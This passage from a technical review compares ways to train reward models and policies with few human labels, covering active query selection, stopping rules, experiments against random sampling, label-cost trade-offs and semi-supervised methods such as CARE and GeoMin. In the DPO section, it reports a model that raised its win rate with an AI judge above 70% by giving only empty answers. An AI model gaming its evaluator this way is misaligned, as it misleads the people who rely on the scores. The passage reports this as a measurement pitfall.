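| Tree | 13.2 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| Cliff walk | −1,236 | −166 | −87 | −133 | −75 |
| Two rooms | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

No selection rule was best on every task. Selecting with equal probability was by far the worst rule on the cliff walk and the best on the two-room task. The two rooms are connected by a narrow passage that seldom appears in the recordings, so rules based on visits tend to miss it. On the graph and tree tasks, the best half of the labels gave about the same payoff as the best 90%, but on the cliff walk more labels still helped a lot.

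To find good sets of states, Chaudhari and colleagues also used an evaluator that returns the true expected payoff of any policy. Their greedy method adds the state s that increases this payoff most:

gain = payoff(labelled states + s) − payoff(labelled states).

For 50 states and a budget of 25, the greedy method takes 950 evaluations. Trying every possible set would take about 10¹⁴ evaluations, or more than 100,000 years at 2,000 a minute. The greedy method came close to the best possible result in many cases, and the sets it found also worked on new recordings of the same task.

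The evaluator is of limited use to designers because it needs so much feedback. For the robot arm, they would have to train 950 policies and measure the true payoff of each, which takes far more feedback than the 25 labels it helps to choose. The description of the best sets is more useful. These sets contained states along the best route, nearby states from which the agent can recover after a slip, and, even with small budgets, states with penalties. For the table task, this suggests labelling the moments when a cup enters the rack, when the gripper almost drops one, and when a glass breaks.

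### When a label stops being worth its price

A query rule ranks the questions, but designers also need to know when to stop asking. In Krueger and colleagues' setup, the agent loses a fixed amount of payoff each time it asks to see a reward, so a label is worth requesting if it is expected to increase the total payoff by more than that amount.

Suppose the robot arm's current policy is known to succeed in 50% of episodes. The designers have a new policy that they think has a 40% chance of succeeding in 60% of episodes and a 60% chance of succeeding in 30%. Its expected success rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42, so without more labels they keep the current one. The arm has another 1,000 tables to tidy, and a label costs as much as one tidy table is worth.

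If the designers knew which case was true, they would switch 40% of the time and gain 0.1 per table, so perfect knowledge is worth 0.4 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 40 tidy tables. One label on the new policy is worth nothing, because even a success raises the expected success rate only to 0.47, and the designers still keep the old policy. Two labels can lead them to switch. The probability that both show successes is 0.198, and the expected success rate is then 0.518. On average, the two labels gain 0.198 × 0.018 × 1,000 = 3.6 tables and cost 2.

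A rule that values one label at a time would stop at once in this example. Krueger and colleagues warn about exactly this, and they propose a rule that estimates how many labels in a row it would take to change the agent's mind:

ask if price × labels needed < α · expected loss from deciding now.

The factor α adjusts how readily the agent asks. In the example, the agent needs two labels and the expected loss is 40 tables, so it asks. In simulated choices among a few fixed options, this rule never quite beat the best alternative but was more consistent across different penalties for asking. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to planning over what the agent would know after each possible answer, which takes later questions into account.

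For tasks with several steps, Krueger and colleagues used a simpler formula. The number of labels to buy for a state is

N = k · (episodes left) · (value of knowing the reward, per episode) / price,

where k is another adjustable factor. It worked well in a task in which most states are unavoidable and therefore not worth a label. In a second task, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, agents that used it earned more reward but bought so many labels that they did worse overall. When labels were expensive, never asking did remarkably well there.

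Both formulas give labels more value early on, when more episodes remain in which to use them. Krueger and colleagues show that with a fixed set of options, the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that skips a question learns nothing by skipping and has less time left to use an answer. This plan doesn't suit the robot arm during training, because its changing policy keeps producing new kinds of episodes to ask about.

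In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) measure a question's value in bits and stop when the best remaining question would gain fewer bits than the rater's time is worth. They prove that looking one question ahead is enough to decide when to stop. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so no later question can be expected to gain more than the best one available now. The proof doesn't apply when value is measured in payoff, as the two labels in the example show. The designers must also decide how many bits a minute of a rater's time is worth, which the task doesn't determine.

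### Questions that raters can answer reliably

Some questions waste raters' time because the answers are unreliable. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate. Any speed between 0 and 10 metres per second is equally likely, so the question that would rule out the most possibilities compares 4.9 with 5.1, but people can't see the difference between those speeds.

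A popular rule called volume removal leads to such questions. It prefers questions whose answers are expected to rule out as many possible reward functions as they can. For two clips, its score is

1 − [P̄² + (1 − P̄)²],

where P̄ is the probability that the rater prefers the first clip, averaged over the reward functions that are still possible. The score is highest at P̄ = 0.5. Two identical clips reach this maximum, although the answer reveals nothing. So does an ideal question, for which half of the reward functions make the first clip the clear winner and the other half the second. Volume removal fails for the same reason as entropy on steps X and Y: it uses only the average.

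Information gain separates the two cases, as it did for X and Y. Bıyık and colleagues interpret its first term, the entropy of the average prediction, as the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and its second, the average entropy under each possible reward function, as the rater's. A good question is one the robot can't predict but the rater can answer confidently.

Fifteen people answered questions chosen by information gain and by volume removal on two simulated tasks, and 12 people did the same on a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced them. People found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those answers. In tests with simulated raters, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than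 volume removal and slightly fewer than random questions. Allowing the answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further.

Zhao and Jun seem to recommend the opposite, since they consider near-ties the most useful comparisons. Their aim is to predict the winner of every pair correctly. Suppose the difference in reward between two clips is known to be between 0.5 and 2.5. The first clip is certainly better, even though the range is wide. For another pair, the difference is between −0.1 and 0.3. Either clip could be better, so that pair should be labelled next, although its range is much narrower. D-optimal and G-optimal designs depend only on the widths of the ranges and would favour the first pair.

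The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because there are two kinds of near-tie. In the first, the clips are almost the same, such as two at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, and the answer reveals almost nothing about what the rater values. In the second, the clips differ in several ways that happen to balance out. For example, one clip might show two cups racked and a spoon dropped, while the other shows one cup racked neatly. This question is hard, but it may be worth asking several times because the answer shows how the rater weighs a cup against a spoon. If the aim is only a good policy, many near-ties don't matter, since choosing the slightly worse option makes little difference.

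Bıyık and colleagues note that their method is only as good as its model of how people answer. The model treats a question as easy if the two clips differ greatly in predicted reward. Comparing the table with the broken glass behind the rack to a half-tidied table would count as easy. Raters would answer quickly and confidently, but they would choose the wrong clip because the camera doesn't show the glass.

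## Experiments comparing active querying with random sampling

A fair test compares a query rule with random sampling using the same number of labels for each. Random sampling is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because choosing queries at random takes no computation and isn't affected by the predictor's mistakes. Active querying has done better than random sampling in some published tests and the same or worse in others. Most of these tests used labels from a program or another AI model, because repeating an experiment many times with human raters would be expensive.

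### First results, 2017 to 2023

In their 2017 work on human preferences, Christiano and colleagues compared asking about random pairs of clips with asking about the pairs on which their system's predictors disagreed most. A program supplied the labels from the true reward, 700 on each simulated robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game. The researchers measured the true reward that the agent earned. On some tasks, asking about disagreements did worse than asking at random. They called their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of each answer, as Krueger and colleagues had studied, but left that for later work.

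In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested ensemble-based queries on language reward models trained on comparisons of texts and found no gain over random sampling. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that they matched the observed frequencies, but disagreement among its members was only weakly correlated with its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

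In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) estimated that actively selected labels were about 2.6 times as efficient as random ones for training process reward models, which are reward predictors that judge each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem. People had labelled the steps in their main dataset, but in this comparison a large reward model trained on those labels replaced the human raters. A small predictor first scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers then selected those it scored as most convincing, filling 80% of the places with solutions whose final answer was wrong, and the large model labelled their steps. They judged each newly trained predictor by how often it picked a correct solution from many candidates.

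This rule selects the predictor's confident mistakes rather than uncertain cases, which is possible because the researchers knew the correct final answers. The robot arm's designers could do the same if they had an easy check that detects some failures, such as weighing the arm's waste bin for broken glass. Raters would then watch the episodes that the predictor rates highly but that fail the check.

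At the largest budget, 200 of the 1,000 solutions per problem, the gain fell slightly short of the trend. Lightman and colleagues thought this was because the selected solutions had become less varied. They also tried retraining the small predictor between rounds of labelling, as is usual in active learning, but this was unstable and didn't improve the results.

### Gains from skipping the easy cases

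Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, trained the same kind of predictor with a simpler rule. Their method, ActPRM, uses one language model with several small output layers, which serve as an ensemble. ActPRM checks each solution's steps up to the first one that the ensemble considers wrong. It requests labels for the whole solution if, for any of these steps, the average prediction is less than 95% confident or the standard deviation across the output layers exceeds 0.005. A larger language model, QwQ-32B, supplied the labels.

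The first test used solutions to 100,000 mathematics problems. It measured F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score means the predictor finds the first wrong step in flawed solutions without flagging correct ones. With half the labels, the active method ActPRM reached 0.673, which matched training on all of them and was 0.033 higher than random selection with the same budget. It finished at 0.680 after using 62.5% of the labels.

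Two choices in this test favour ActPRM. Duan and colleagues tried twelve combinations of thresholds and highlighted the one that did best on the test benchmark, although most of the others also beat random selection. Their random baseline was a set of intermediate results from a single run through the shuffled data. A run planned from the start to use only half the data might have done a little better.

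A second test avoids the problem with the baseline. Of more than a million new solutions, 563,030 met ActPRM's criteria for labelling. The same predictor was then trained further on either 256,000 of these or 256,000 drawn at random from the full million. The selected solutions gave consistently better results. Since about half of the random sample also met ActPRM's criteria, the comparison probably understates the difference between training on doubtful solutions and training on easy ones.

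The gain from selection can be much larger in theory. Zhao and Jun, whose rule favours comparisons with an uncertain winner, analyse a case with d unrelated kinds of comparison. The rewards differ by 1 in every kind but one, where they differ by a small amount ε. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, a rule that always reduces the largest uncertainty needs d/ε² labels to get every winner right, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. Random sampling would also need about 10,000, because the close comparison requires about 100 labels and receives only one in every hundred.

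The calculation assumes that the close comparison is worth getting right and that the answers follow a known formula. Zhao and Jun also give a second algorithm with a guarantee for more general cases, but it collects its whole set of labels twice, because the error bound holds only for labels that had no influence on which questions the program selected. On real preference datasets and synthetic data, they report a more accurate reward predictor than existing methods produce, and better results in picking the best of several candidate answers. They leave open how far a more accurate predictor improves the language model trained on it.

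### When the selected pairs train the policy directly

The tests so far used labels to train a predictor. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate predictor. It gives each answer an implied reward,

implied reward = β · log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer, and β is a constant. The loss is the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy between these implied rewards and the judge's choice, so every labelled pair changes the policy itself.

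*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection for this kind of training. Four language models with up to 7 billion parameters answered prompts in three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, being helpful and following general instructions. The active rule first picked the prompts to which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers whose implied rewards differed most. All the labels came from AI judges, ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. The main measure was how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

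Oh and colleagues report average win rates over three runs for 27 combinations of model, task and judge. Random pairs did better in 17 and actively selected pairs in 10, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. When a GPT-5 model was the judge, random pairs did better in all six comparisons. The largest gap was on the harmlessness task, where a model with 1.7 billion parameters won 85.1% of the time after training on random pairs and 66.4% after training on actively selected pairs.

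Win rates can be misleading. On the harmlessness task, one model's win rate with the judge rose above 70% even though it had learned to give only empty answers. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Active selection seemed to preserve the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2B. With two of the judges, its average accuracy fell by 9.6 and 12.4 percentage points after training on random harmlessness pairs, but hardly changed after training on selected ones.

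An average loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 is roughly what three runs would produce if only one collapsed, so active selection's apparent protection against collapse could come from very few runs. The protection was also inconsistent elsewhere. On the instruction task, a Llama model trained with the weakest judge lost an average of 9.4 points under active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs. With another judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods.

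One cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random pairs, a factor of 20.2. The extra time matters most when labels are cheap, as they are here with an AI judge.

These results provide little evidence about how to select data for a reward predictor. With DPO, the policy trains only on the selected pairs, so an unusual selection directly changes what it learns. With a reward predictor, the policy can also learn from unlabelled episodes. If the robot arm's raters label only episodes with teapots, a predictor trained on those labels can still score the arm's other recordings, and the policy can learn from all of them.

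Choosing pairs with large differences in implied reward may also have hurt performance. In DPO, a pair's influence on the update is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the implied rewards give to the judge's choice. If the implied rewards differ by 3, this factor is 0.05 when the judge agrees with the model and 0.95 when it disagrees. If they are equal, it is 0.5 either way. The rule therefore picks many pairs that barely change the model and a few that change it a lot, including any on which the judge is mistaken. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule, so their results don't show whether another would have done better.

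### One query rule with five kinds of uncertainty

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) varied how the reward predictor measures its uncertainty while keeping the query rule the same. The experiments used twelve datasets of simulated walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and a point moving through mazes. After eight initial comparisons, each predictor received 60 more from a pool of 150,000 pairs of clips, chosen either at random or by information gain. A program generated the labels from the true reward and got about 5% to 15% of them wrong.

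Besides dropout and an ensemble of five networks, they tested three methods. Laplace approximation models the plausible network weights as a bell curve centred on the fitted weights. Last-layer sampling draws many plausible sets of weights for the final layer. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty along 200 directions in which the weights can vary and updates this estimate after every label.

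The measure was the log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out comparisons, which is higher when the predictor assigns higher probability to the correct choices. The table shows the average difference over the whole series of queries. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if selection made no difference.

| Measure of uncertainty | Gain from active queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
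| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active queries helped the first three methods, while Zhou and Biyik conclude that their own method did about as well with random queries. The choice of predictor mattered more than the choice of queries. PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 above the ensemble when both used active queries, so even with random queries it was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active ones. Part of this lead was there before the first query, when PreferenceEKF often predicted comparisons much better than the other methods.

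Selecting queries took far less time here than in the DPO experiment. For PreferenceEKF, a run took 12.1 minutes with active queries and 9.9 with random ones.

When Zhou and Biyik used the predictors to train policies offline, the gains in prediction didn't carry over, and all the methods led to similar rewards. They also repeated the prediction test with stored comparisons from crowd workers. No active version beat its random counterpart, and none of the methods predicted the workers' choices well. They attribute this to differences in what the workers wanted, which their predictors could not represent.

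### Simulated crowds with unreliable raters

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also studied groups of raters, but simulated them. A trained policy stood in for an expert, and four artificial raters labelled single actions "right" or "wrong" with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%. The agent also received the task's ordinary reward, and the feedback changed its policy directly.

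The system estimates how reliable each rater is and weights their feedback accordingly. If a rater is correct with probability C, their approval multiplies an action's weight in the policy by C/(1 − C). For the four raters, these factors are 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43. The last rater's approval counts against an action because that rater is wrong more often than right. If all four approve, the action's weight is multiplied by about 23.

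The active method selected questions about the actions it was most uncertain were the best choice. On three grid games, the gain over random questions depended on the layout. In one version of Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross ice without falling into a hole, the score for learning speed was 38.6 with active questions and 38.3 with random ones. In the version with the most passages that the agent had to go through, the score was 26.4 with active questions and 19.1 with random ones.

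The last task was to control the blood sugar of simulated diabetes patients. Averaged over training, active querying raised the share of time in the healthy range from 49.5% to 54.4% for a child, from 69.6% to 75.6% for an adolescent and from 80.4% to 88.6% for an adult. Erskine and colleagues used five runs per patient and a method that stores a separate value for each state and action, which wouldn't work on camera images without major changes.

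### What explains the failures

Poor uncertainty estimates are the best-documented explanation. Gleave and Irving measured the problem directly, and the failure of dropout in Zhou and Biyik's comparison is consistent with it. But PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and still gained almost nothing from active queries. Calibration concerns the average prediction, while a query rule depends on how the plausible predictors differ. In Gleave and Irving's ensemble, the average prediction was calibrated but the disagreement between members was uninformative. PreferenceEKF may also have learned so quickly from random comparisons that active selection could add little.

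A second explanation is that the rule uses its labels on noisy items. Zhou and Biyik's artificial raters answered close comparisons almost at random, and an entropy rule scores such comparisons highly. When the researchers replaced information gain with entropy or disagreement, active queries no longer helped PreferenceEKF or last-layer sampling. Information gain was the best of the three rules overall and entropy the worst, as this explanation predicts.

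ActPRM shows that low confidence can still be a useful signal. Duan and colleagues got better results selecting solutions by both disagreement and low confidence than by either alone. A step in a mathematical solution is usually either right or wrong, so low confidence mostly reflects gaps in what the predictor has learned. That isn't true of the table with upside-down cups, because raters judge it differently.

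The evidence on near-duplicates is limited. Near-duplicates can't account for the weak results of dropout and PreferenceEKF, because the program chose one comparison at a time and updated the predictor before choosing the next. ActPRM's thresholds exclude easy solutions but keep more than half of the pool, so the selected data remain varied. Only Lightman and colleagues attributed a shortfall to a lack of variety, and they didn't test this explanation separately. Oh and colleagues consider variety the main advantage of random pairs, but they didn't try a rule that selects for variety.

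They also suspect that a modern language model's answers are informative enough whichever pairs the program picks. The larger the share of the pool that is worth labelling, the less active querying can gain. If that share is q, then a share q of the labels from random sampling are useful, and even a perfect rule can improve on this by a factor of at most 1/q. ActPRM found 53% of the million solutions worth labelling, which limits the improvement to a factor of 1.9. If only 5% of the robot arm's episodes contain a hidden glass, the limit is 20, but reaching it requires a rule that can find those episodes.

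The grid games support this explanation. On maps with many good routes, the agent may be unsure which of several acceptable actions is best, but the answer hardly matters. Erskine and colleagues argue that random questions then work about as well as selected ones. Where every route leads through the same passage, a few decisions determine success, so asking about them helps.

Finally, raters may make most of their mistakes on the cases that an active rule selects. Suppose the predictor gives each clip in a difficult pair a 50% chance of being better, and raters get such pairs wrong 40% of the time. One label then provides only 0.03 bits of information about which clip is better. If raters get easy pairs wrong only 5% of the time, a label on an easy pair provides 0.17 bits, almost six times as much, even though the predictor is already 95% sure of the answer.

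None of these experiments isolates this effect in people. Erskine and colleagues gave each artificial rater the same error rate on easy and hard cases. Zhou and Biyik's artificial raters erred most on close pairs, and information gain still helped three of the five methods. However, those errors followed the same Bradley-Terry formula that was built into the predictors. The benefit disappeared with real crowd workers. Mistakes on hard cases or differences in the workers' preferences could explain this.

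### Checks before paying for active selection

The robot arm's designers can test most of these explanations with randomly sampled labels they need anyway. They can start by grouping held-out labels by σ, as before. If the predictor's errors are no larger where σ is larger, a rule based on σ takes more work than random sampling but still chooses almost at random.

Designers can then estimate how much active querying could improve on random sampling. Suppose the predictor is confident about 600 of the 900 unlabelled episodes and, judging by held-out labels, is nearly always right about such episodes. At least a third of a random sample would be useful, so active querying could improve on that by a factor of three at most. If the held-out labels show mistakes among the episodes the predictor is confident about, the designers should look for an outside signal of failure, such as the final answers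 that Lightman and colleagues used.

Rater reliability takes a small additional purchase. Two raters independently label the same 20 episodes picked by the rule and the same 20 picked at random, using "tidy" or "not tidy". If each rater errs with probability e, independently of the other, they agree with probability

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 90% on the random episodes implies an error rate of about 5%, and agreement of 60% on the selected ones implies about 28%. When the predictor is completely unsure, a label provides 0.70 bits at the 5% error rate but only 0.15 bits at 28%. With 20 episodes in each group, only a gap about this wide would be distinguishable from chance. The raters can also note how many of the selected recordings show nearly the same thing. If most of them do, the program needs a rule that favours variety within a batch.

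A replay shows whether these factors add up to a gain. It needs a larger set of cheap labels, such as 2,500 comparisons from an earlier version of the arm:

1. Put 500 randomly chosen comparisons aside for testing, and hide the answers to the other 2,000.
2. Let the query rule reveal 400 answers, refitting the predictor after each batch.
3. Train a second predictor on 400 answers revealed at random.
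4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random seeds, and compare the two predictors on the test set.
5. Increase the random budget until the second predictor does as well as the first.

If random sampling needs 520 labels to match 400 chosen by the active rule, the rule needs about 23% fewer labels. The designers should fix the rule's thresholds before they look at the test set. Otherwise, the comparison will favour the active rule, because random sampling has no settings to adjust.

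Zhou and Biyik found that a better predictor may not produce a better policy. Before relying on the rule, the designers should train policies on both predictors and compare the policies' true returns over several runs. In many of the DPO experiments, the win rate varied by 2 percentage points or more between runs. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so an advantage of 2 points would be weak evidence.

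Whether active querying saves time overall depends on how long each episode takes to score. If the selection rule leaves raters with 23 fewer episodes to score out of 100, and each takes two minutes, they save 46 minutes, which is less than it takes to write and test the selection program. If each score requires a three-hour inspection, they save 69 hours.

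## Comparing the three approaches under one label budget

The robot arm's designers have 1,000 recorded episodes, a budget of 100 scores and three approaches to choose from. Most published experiments test one approach against its own baseline, so their results can't be used to rank the three. A direct comparison has to give every method the same label budget, episodes and computing time.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

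Comparing the three approaches on the robot arm would take five kinds of training run, all starting from the same policy. Labelled-only training would use 100 randomly chosen scores, and supervised and semi-supervised reward learning would each use the same 100. Active reward learning would use 100 scores chosen by a query rule, and fully labelled training would use all 1,000.

As with MemReward, the most informative measure is what share of the gap between labelled-only and fully labelled training a method closes. A method that scores below the labelled-only result would have done better without the unlabelled episodes.

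Every true score counts towards the budget, whatever the designers use it for. If 100 scores are available for training and tuning, a method that needs 20 to set its confidence threshold has 80 left for training, while a method without a threshold can train on all 100. In Konyushkova and colleagues' experiments with step labels, choosing the settings took more labelled episodes than training the predictor. The final test needs separate scores, which also count towards the total.

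Methods that retrain an ensemble after every batch also use more computing time. Researchers can either give the other methods the same computing time or report each method's computing time next to its results.

Each method needs several runs with different random seeds. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, detecting a difference of d (at two standard errors) takes about

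runs per method = 8 · (s/d)².

With s and d both at 5 percentage points, that is eight runs. Each run's policy produces its own episodes, so raters would have to score 8 × (4 × 100 + 1,000) = 11,200 episodes to find out how best to use 100 labels. Full comparisons are therefore practical only where a program can supply the true labels.

### How the price of a label changes the choice

In his 2016 essay, Christiano suggested minimising N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes and F the number with labels. The total is 2,002,000 for 2,000 episodes that are all labelled, and 210,000 for 10,000 episodes of which 200 are labelled. If both plans lead to equally good policies, the second is much better by this measure, although the agent runs five times as many episodes.

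The factor of 1,000 is a choice, and other tasks need other values. With c for the price of a label and K for a method's extra computing, both measured in episodes, the cost is

cost = N + c · F + K.

Suppose four methods reach the same success rate with the following (invented) requirements.

| Method | N | F | K | Cost at c = 1 | c = 20 | c = 90 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 42,000 | 182,000 | 2,002,000 |
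| Supervised | 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 10,200 | 14,000 | 28,000 | 210,000 |
| Semi-supervised | 10,000 | 170 | 1,000 | 11,170 | 14,400 | 26,300 | 181,000 |
| Active | 10,000 | 150 | 5,000 | 15,150 | 18,000 | 28,500 | 165,000 |

Labelling everything is cheapest when a label costs less than about 4.4 times as much as an episode. Above that, the supervised method is cheapest up to a ratio of about 33, the semi-supervised method up to 200, and the active method beyond 200.

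A rater takes two minutes to watch a video of a robot-arm episode, as long as the robot took to perform it. If an hour of rater time costs the same as an hour of robot time, c is 1, and the designers should score every episode. A three-hour inspection takes as long as 90 of these episodes.

### CARE: trust, ask or discard

*When Self-Belief Misleads*, from May 2026, reports a comparison close to the one described above. The researchers trained language models on 17,398 mathematics questions and gave most methods the true answers to 20% of them. As in TraPO, the model attempts each question eight times, and its most frequent answer serves as the pseudo-label if the true answer is unknown.

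Their own method, CARE (Correction-Aware Reliability Estimation), decides what to do with each question after the model has attempted it:

1. A first classifier estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. CARE trusts the questions with the highest probabilities and trains on their majority answers, but multiplies the learning signal by the estimated probability.
2. A second classifier estimates how much a true answer would correct the training update for each of the other questions. CARE buys the answers with the highest estimates.
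3. CARE discards the remaining questions for this update.

With the settings for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, CARE trusts 16 questions in a batch of 64, requests labels for about 13 and discards 35. On the smallest model, it trusts 10% of the questions and discards about 70%.

Both classifiers are small networks whose inputs include the language model's internal state at the end of each attempt, the length of the attempts and the distribution of answers. They learn from the true answers that CARE has obtained so far. These come only from questions it had not classed as trusted, so the first classifier's confident mistakes can go uncorrected.

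### How much a label would correct

CARE's measure of a label's value is the corrective advantage gap. The advantage is the learning signal for one attempt, its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation. The gap is the distance between the advantages under the true answer, A, and those under the pseudo-label, Ã:

gap = √[Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²].

In the paper's worked example, two of eight attempts give the answer 3, one gives 6, and the other five give something else or no answer. The program uses the most common answer, 3, as the pseudo-label, but the correct answer is 6. With the pseudo-label, the two attempts that answered 3 each get an advantage of 1.73, and the correct attempt gets −0.58. With the true answer, the correct attempt gets 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of eight advantages is 4.41.

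If the majority answer is wrong, m of the G attempts give it and k attempts are correct (at least one), the definition simplifies to

gap = √(2G · [1 + √(mk / ((G − m)(G − k)))]).

| Eight attempts | Gap |
|---|---|
| The majority answer is right | 0 |
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, none is right | 2.83 |
| Two give the same wrong answer, one is right | 4.41 |
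| Five give the same wrong answer, three are right | 5.66 |

When all eight attempts agree on a wrong answer, the gap is zero, because the pseudo-label gives them all a reward of 1, the true answer gives them all 0, and equal rewards produce no learning signal. In the last row, the pseudo-label reverses the update exactly. A larger gap provably lowers the limit on how closely the two updates can agree in direction. In the simplest case, where all attempts influence the network's weights equally and independently, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 − gap²/(2G), which is −0.22 for a gap of 4.41 and −1 for a gap of 5.66.

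Before CARE requests a label, m is known but k is not. The second classifier therefore predicts a probability for each possible k, and the expected gap is the average of the corresponding gaps, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if five attempts agree on a wrong answer (m = 5) and the other three are equally likely to be all right (k = 3) or all wrong (k = 0), the expected gap is (5.66 + 2.83)/2 = 4.24.

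### Results with a fifth of the answers

The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 and for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In the five rows with "votes", every question without a true answer gets a majority-vote pseudo-label.

| Training labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
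| No true answers, only majority votes | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| 20% at random + votes | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| 20% by entropy of the answers + votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 25.5 |
| 20% by low probability + votes | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| 20% by true gap, using the hidden answers + votes | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 27.6 |
| 20% with CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

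Using true answers for a random fifth of the questions changed accuracy by only −1.1 to +0.1 points compared with using none. Choosing the questions by entropy did worse than choosing them at random on three of the four models. CARE closed 71%, 55% and 88% of the accuracy gap between using no true answers and using all of them on the three Qwen models, and the whole gap on Phi-4-mini.

CARE even beat the method that chose questions by their true gap, which a real system could not know. This is probably because that method still trained on majority votes for the other 80% of questions, while CARE discarded most of the doubtful ones. On the smallest model, knowing the true gaps gave no benefit until the bad votes were removed.

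The pattern was more extreme on logic puzzles. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 12.4% of them before training, 10.5% after training with random answers and votes, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with all true answers.

Training times did not differ much. The 4-billion-parameter model took 22.2 hours to train with CARE, 20.5 hours on randomly labelled questions alone and 28.7 hours with all the answers.

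Other parts of the comparison are less secure:

- The budget limits purchases to 20% of the questions in an average batch, and training passes through all the questions twice. If CARE asks about different questions on the second pass, it could buy up to 40% of the answers.
- The results table has one figure per method, with no measure of variation between training runs. Three of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions, and solving one more of those 30 raises the overall average by 0.6 points.
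- The researchers set the share of trusted questions by hand for each model, after trying several values.
- Their stated goal is the accuracy of the best version of the model saved during training, which takes further true answers to identify. But some baselines on the logic puzzles scored below the untrained model, so the tables probably show a later version. Stopping the baselines before they collapsed might have narrowed CARE's lead.

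The semi-supervised baseline is also weak. It combines random labels with unfiltered votes and leaves out both TraPO's selection of reliable votes and MemReward's learned predictor. The study therefore doesn't show that CARE would beat the full version of either method.

### When unlabelled questions make training worse

The researchers also trained the four selection baselines on their purchased answers alone, without any majority votes. All four did better this way. CARE, with its filtered votes, beat most but not all of these labelled-only versions.

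Majority votes can harm training when they stand in for missing labels. In a batch of 64 questions, about 13 have true answers and the other 51 have pseudo-labels set by majority vote. If the majority is right on 60% of those 51, about 20 questions have wrong pseudo-labels, more than the 13 with true answers. Training then reinforces the wrong answers. When the researchers removed only the wrong pseudo-labels, which requires knowing the true answers, training stayed stable.

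*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from another experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and 10% of the answers. The method first trains only on labelled questions, giving extra weight to those where the model's internal states for right and wrong attempts overlap. It also records the typical direction of these states for right attempts and for wrong ones. Later, it accepts a majority vote if the attempts in the majority look like right ones and the others look like wrong ones.

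| Training labels | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 42.7% |
| 10% true answers + all votes | 43.2% |
| 10% true answers + votes selected by TraPO | 43.8% |
| 10% true answers alone, with GeoMin's extra weighting | 46.2% |
| 10% true answers + votes selected by GeoMin | 47.9% |
| All true answers | 46.7% |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that GeoMin outperforms full labelling with a tenth of the answers. But training on that tenth alone came within 0.5 points of full labelling, and the unlabelled questions added only another 1.7 points. The main comparison has no row for ordinary training on the labelled questions, so it is unclear how much of the 46.2% comes from the extra weighting. Without that first stage, accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

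GeoMin's filter accepted 88.5% of the correct votes, and 89.5% of the votes it accepted were correct. TraPO's was nearly as precise, at 81.8%, but accepted only 12.3% of the correct votes, so it left most of the useful unlabelled questions out of training. GeoMin gained less from each increase in labels. Its accuracy was 44.2%, 46.9%, 47.9% and 48.4% with 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the answers labelled.

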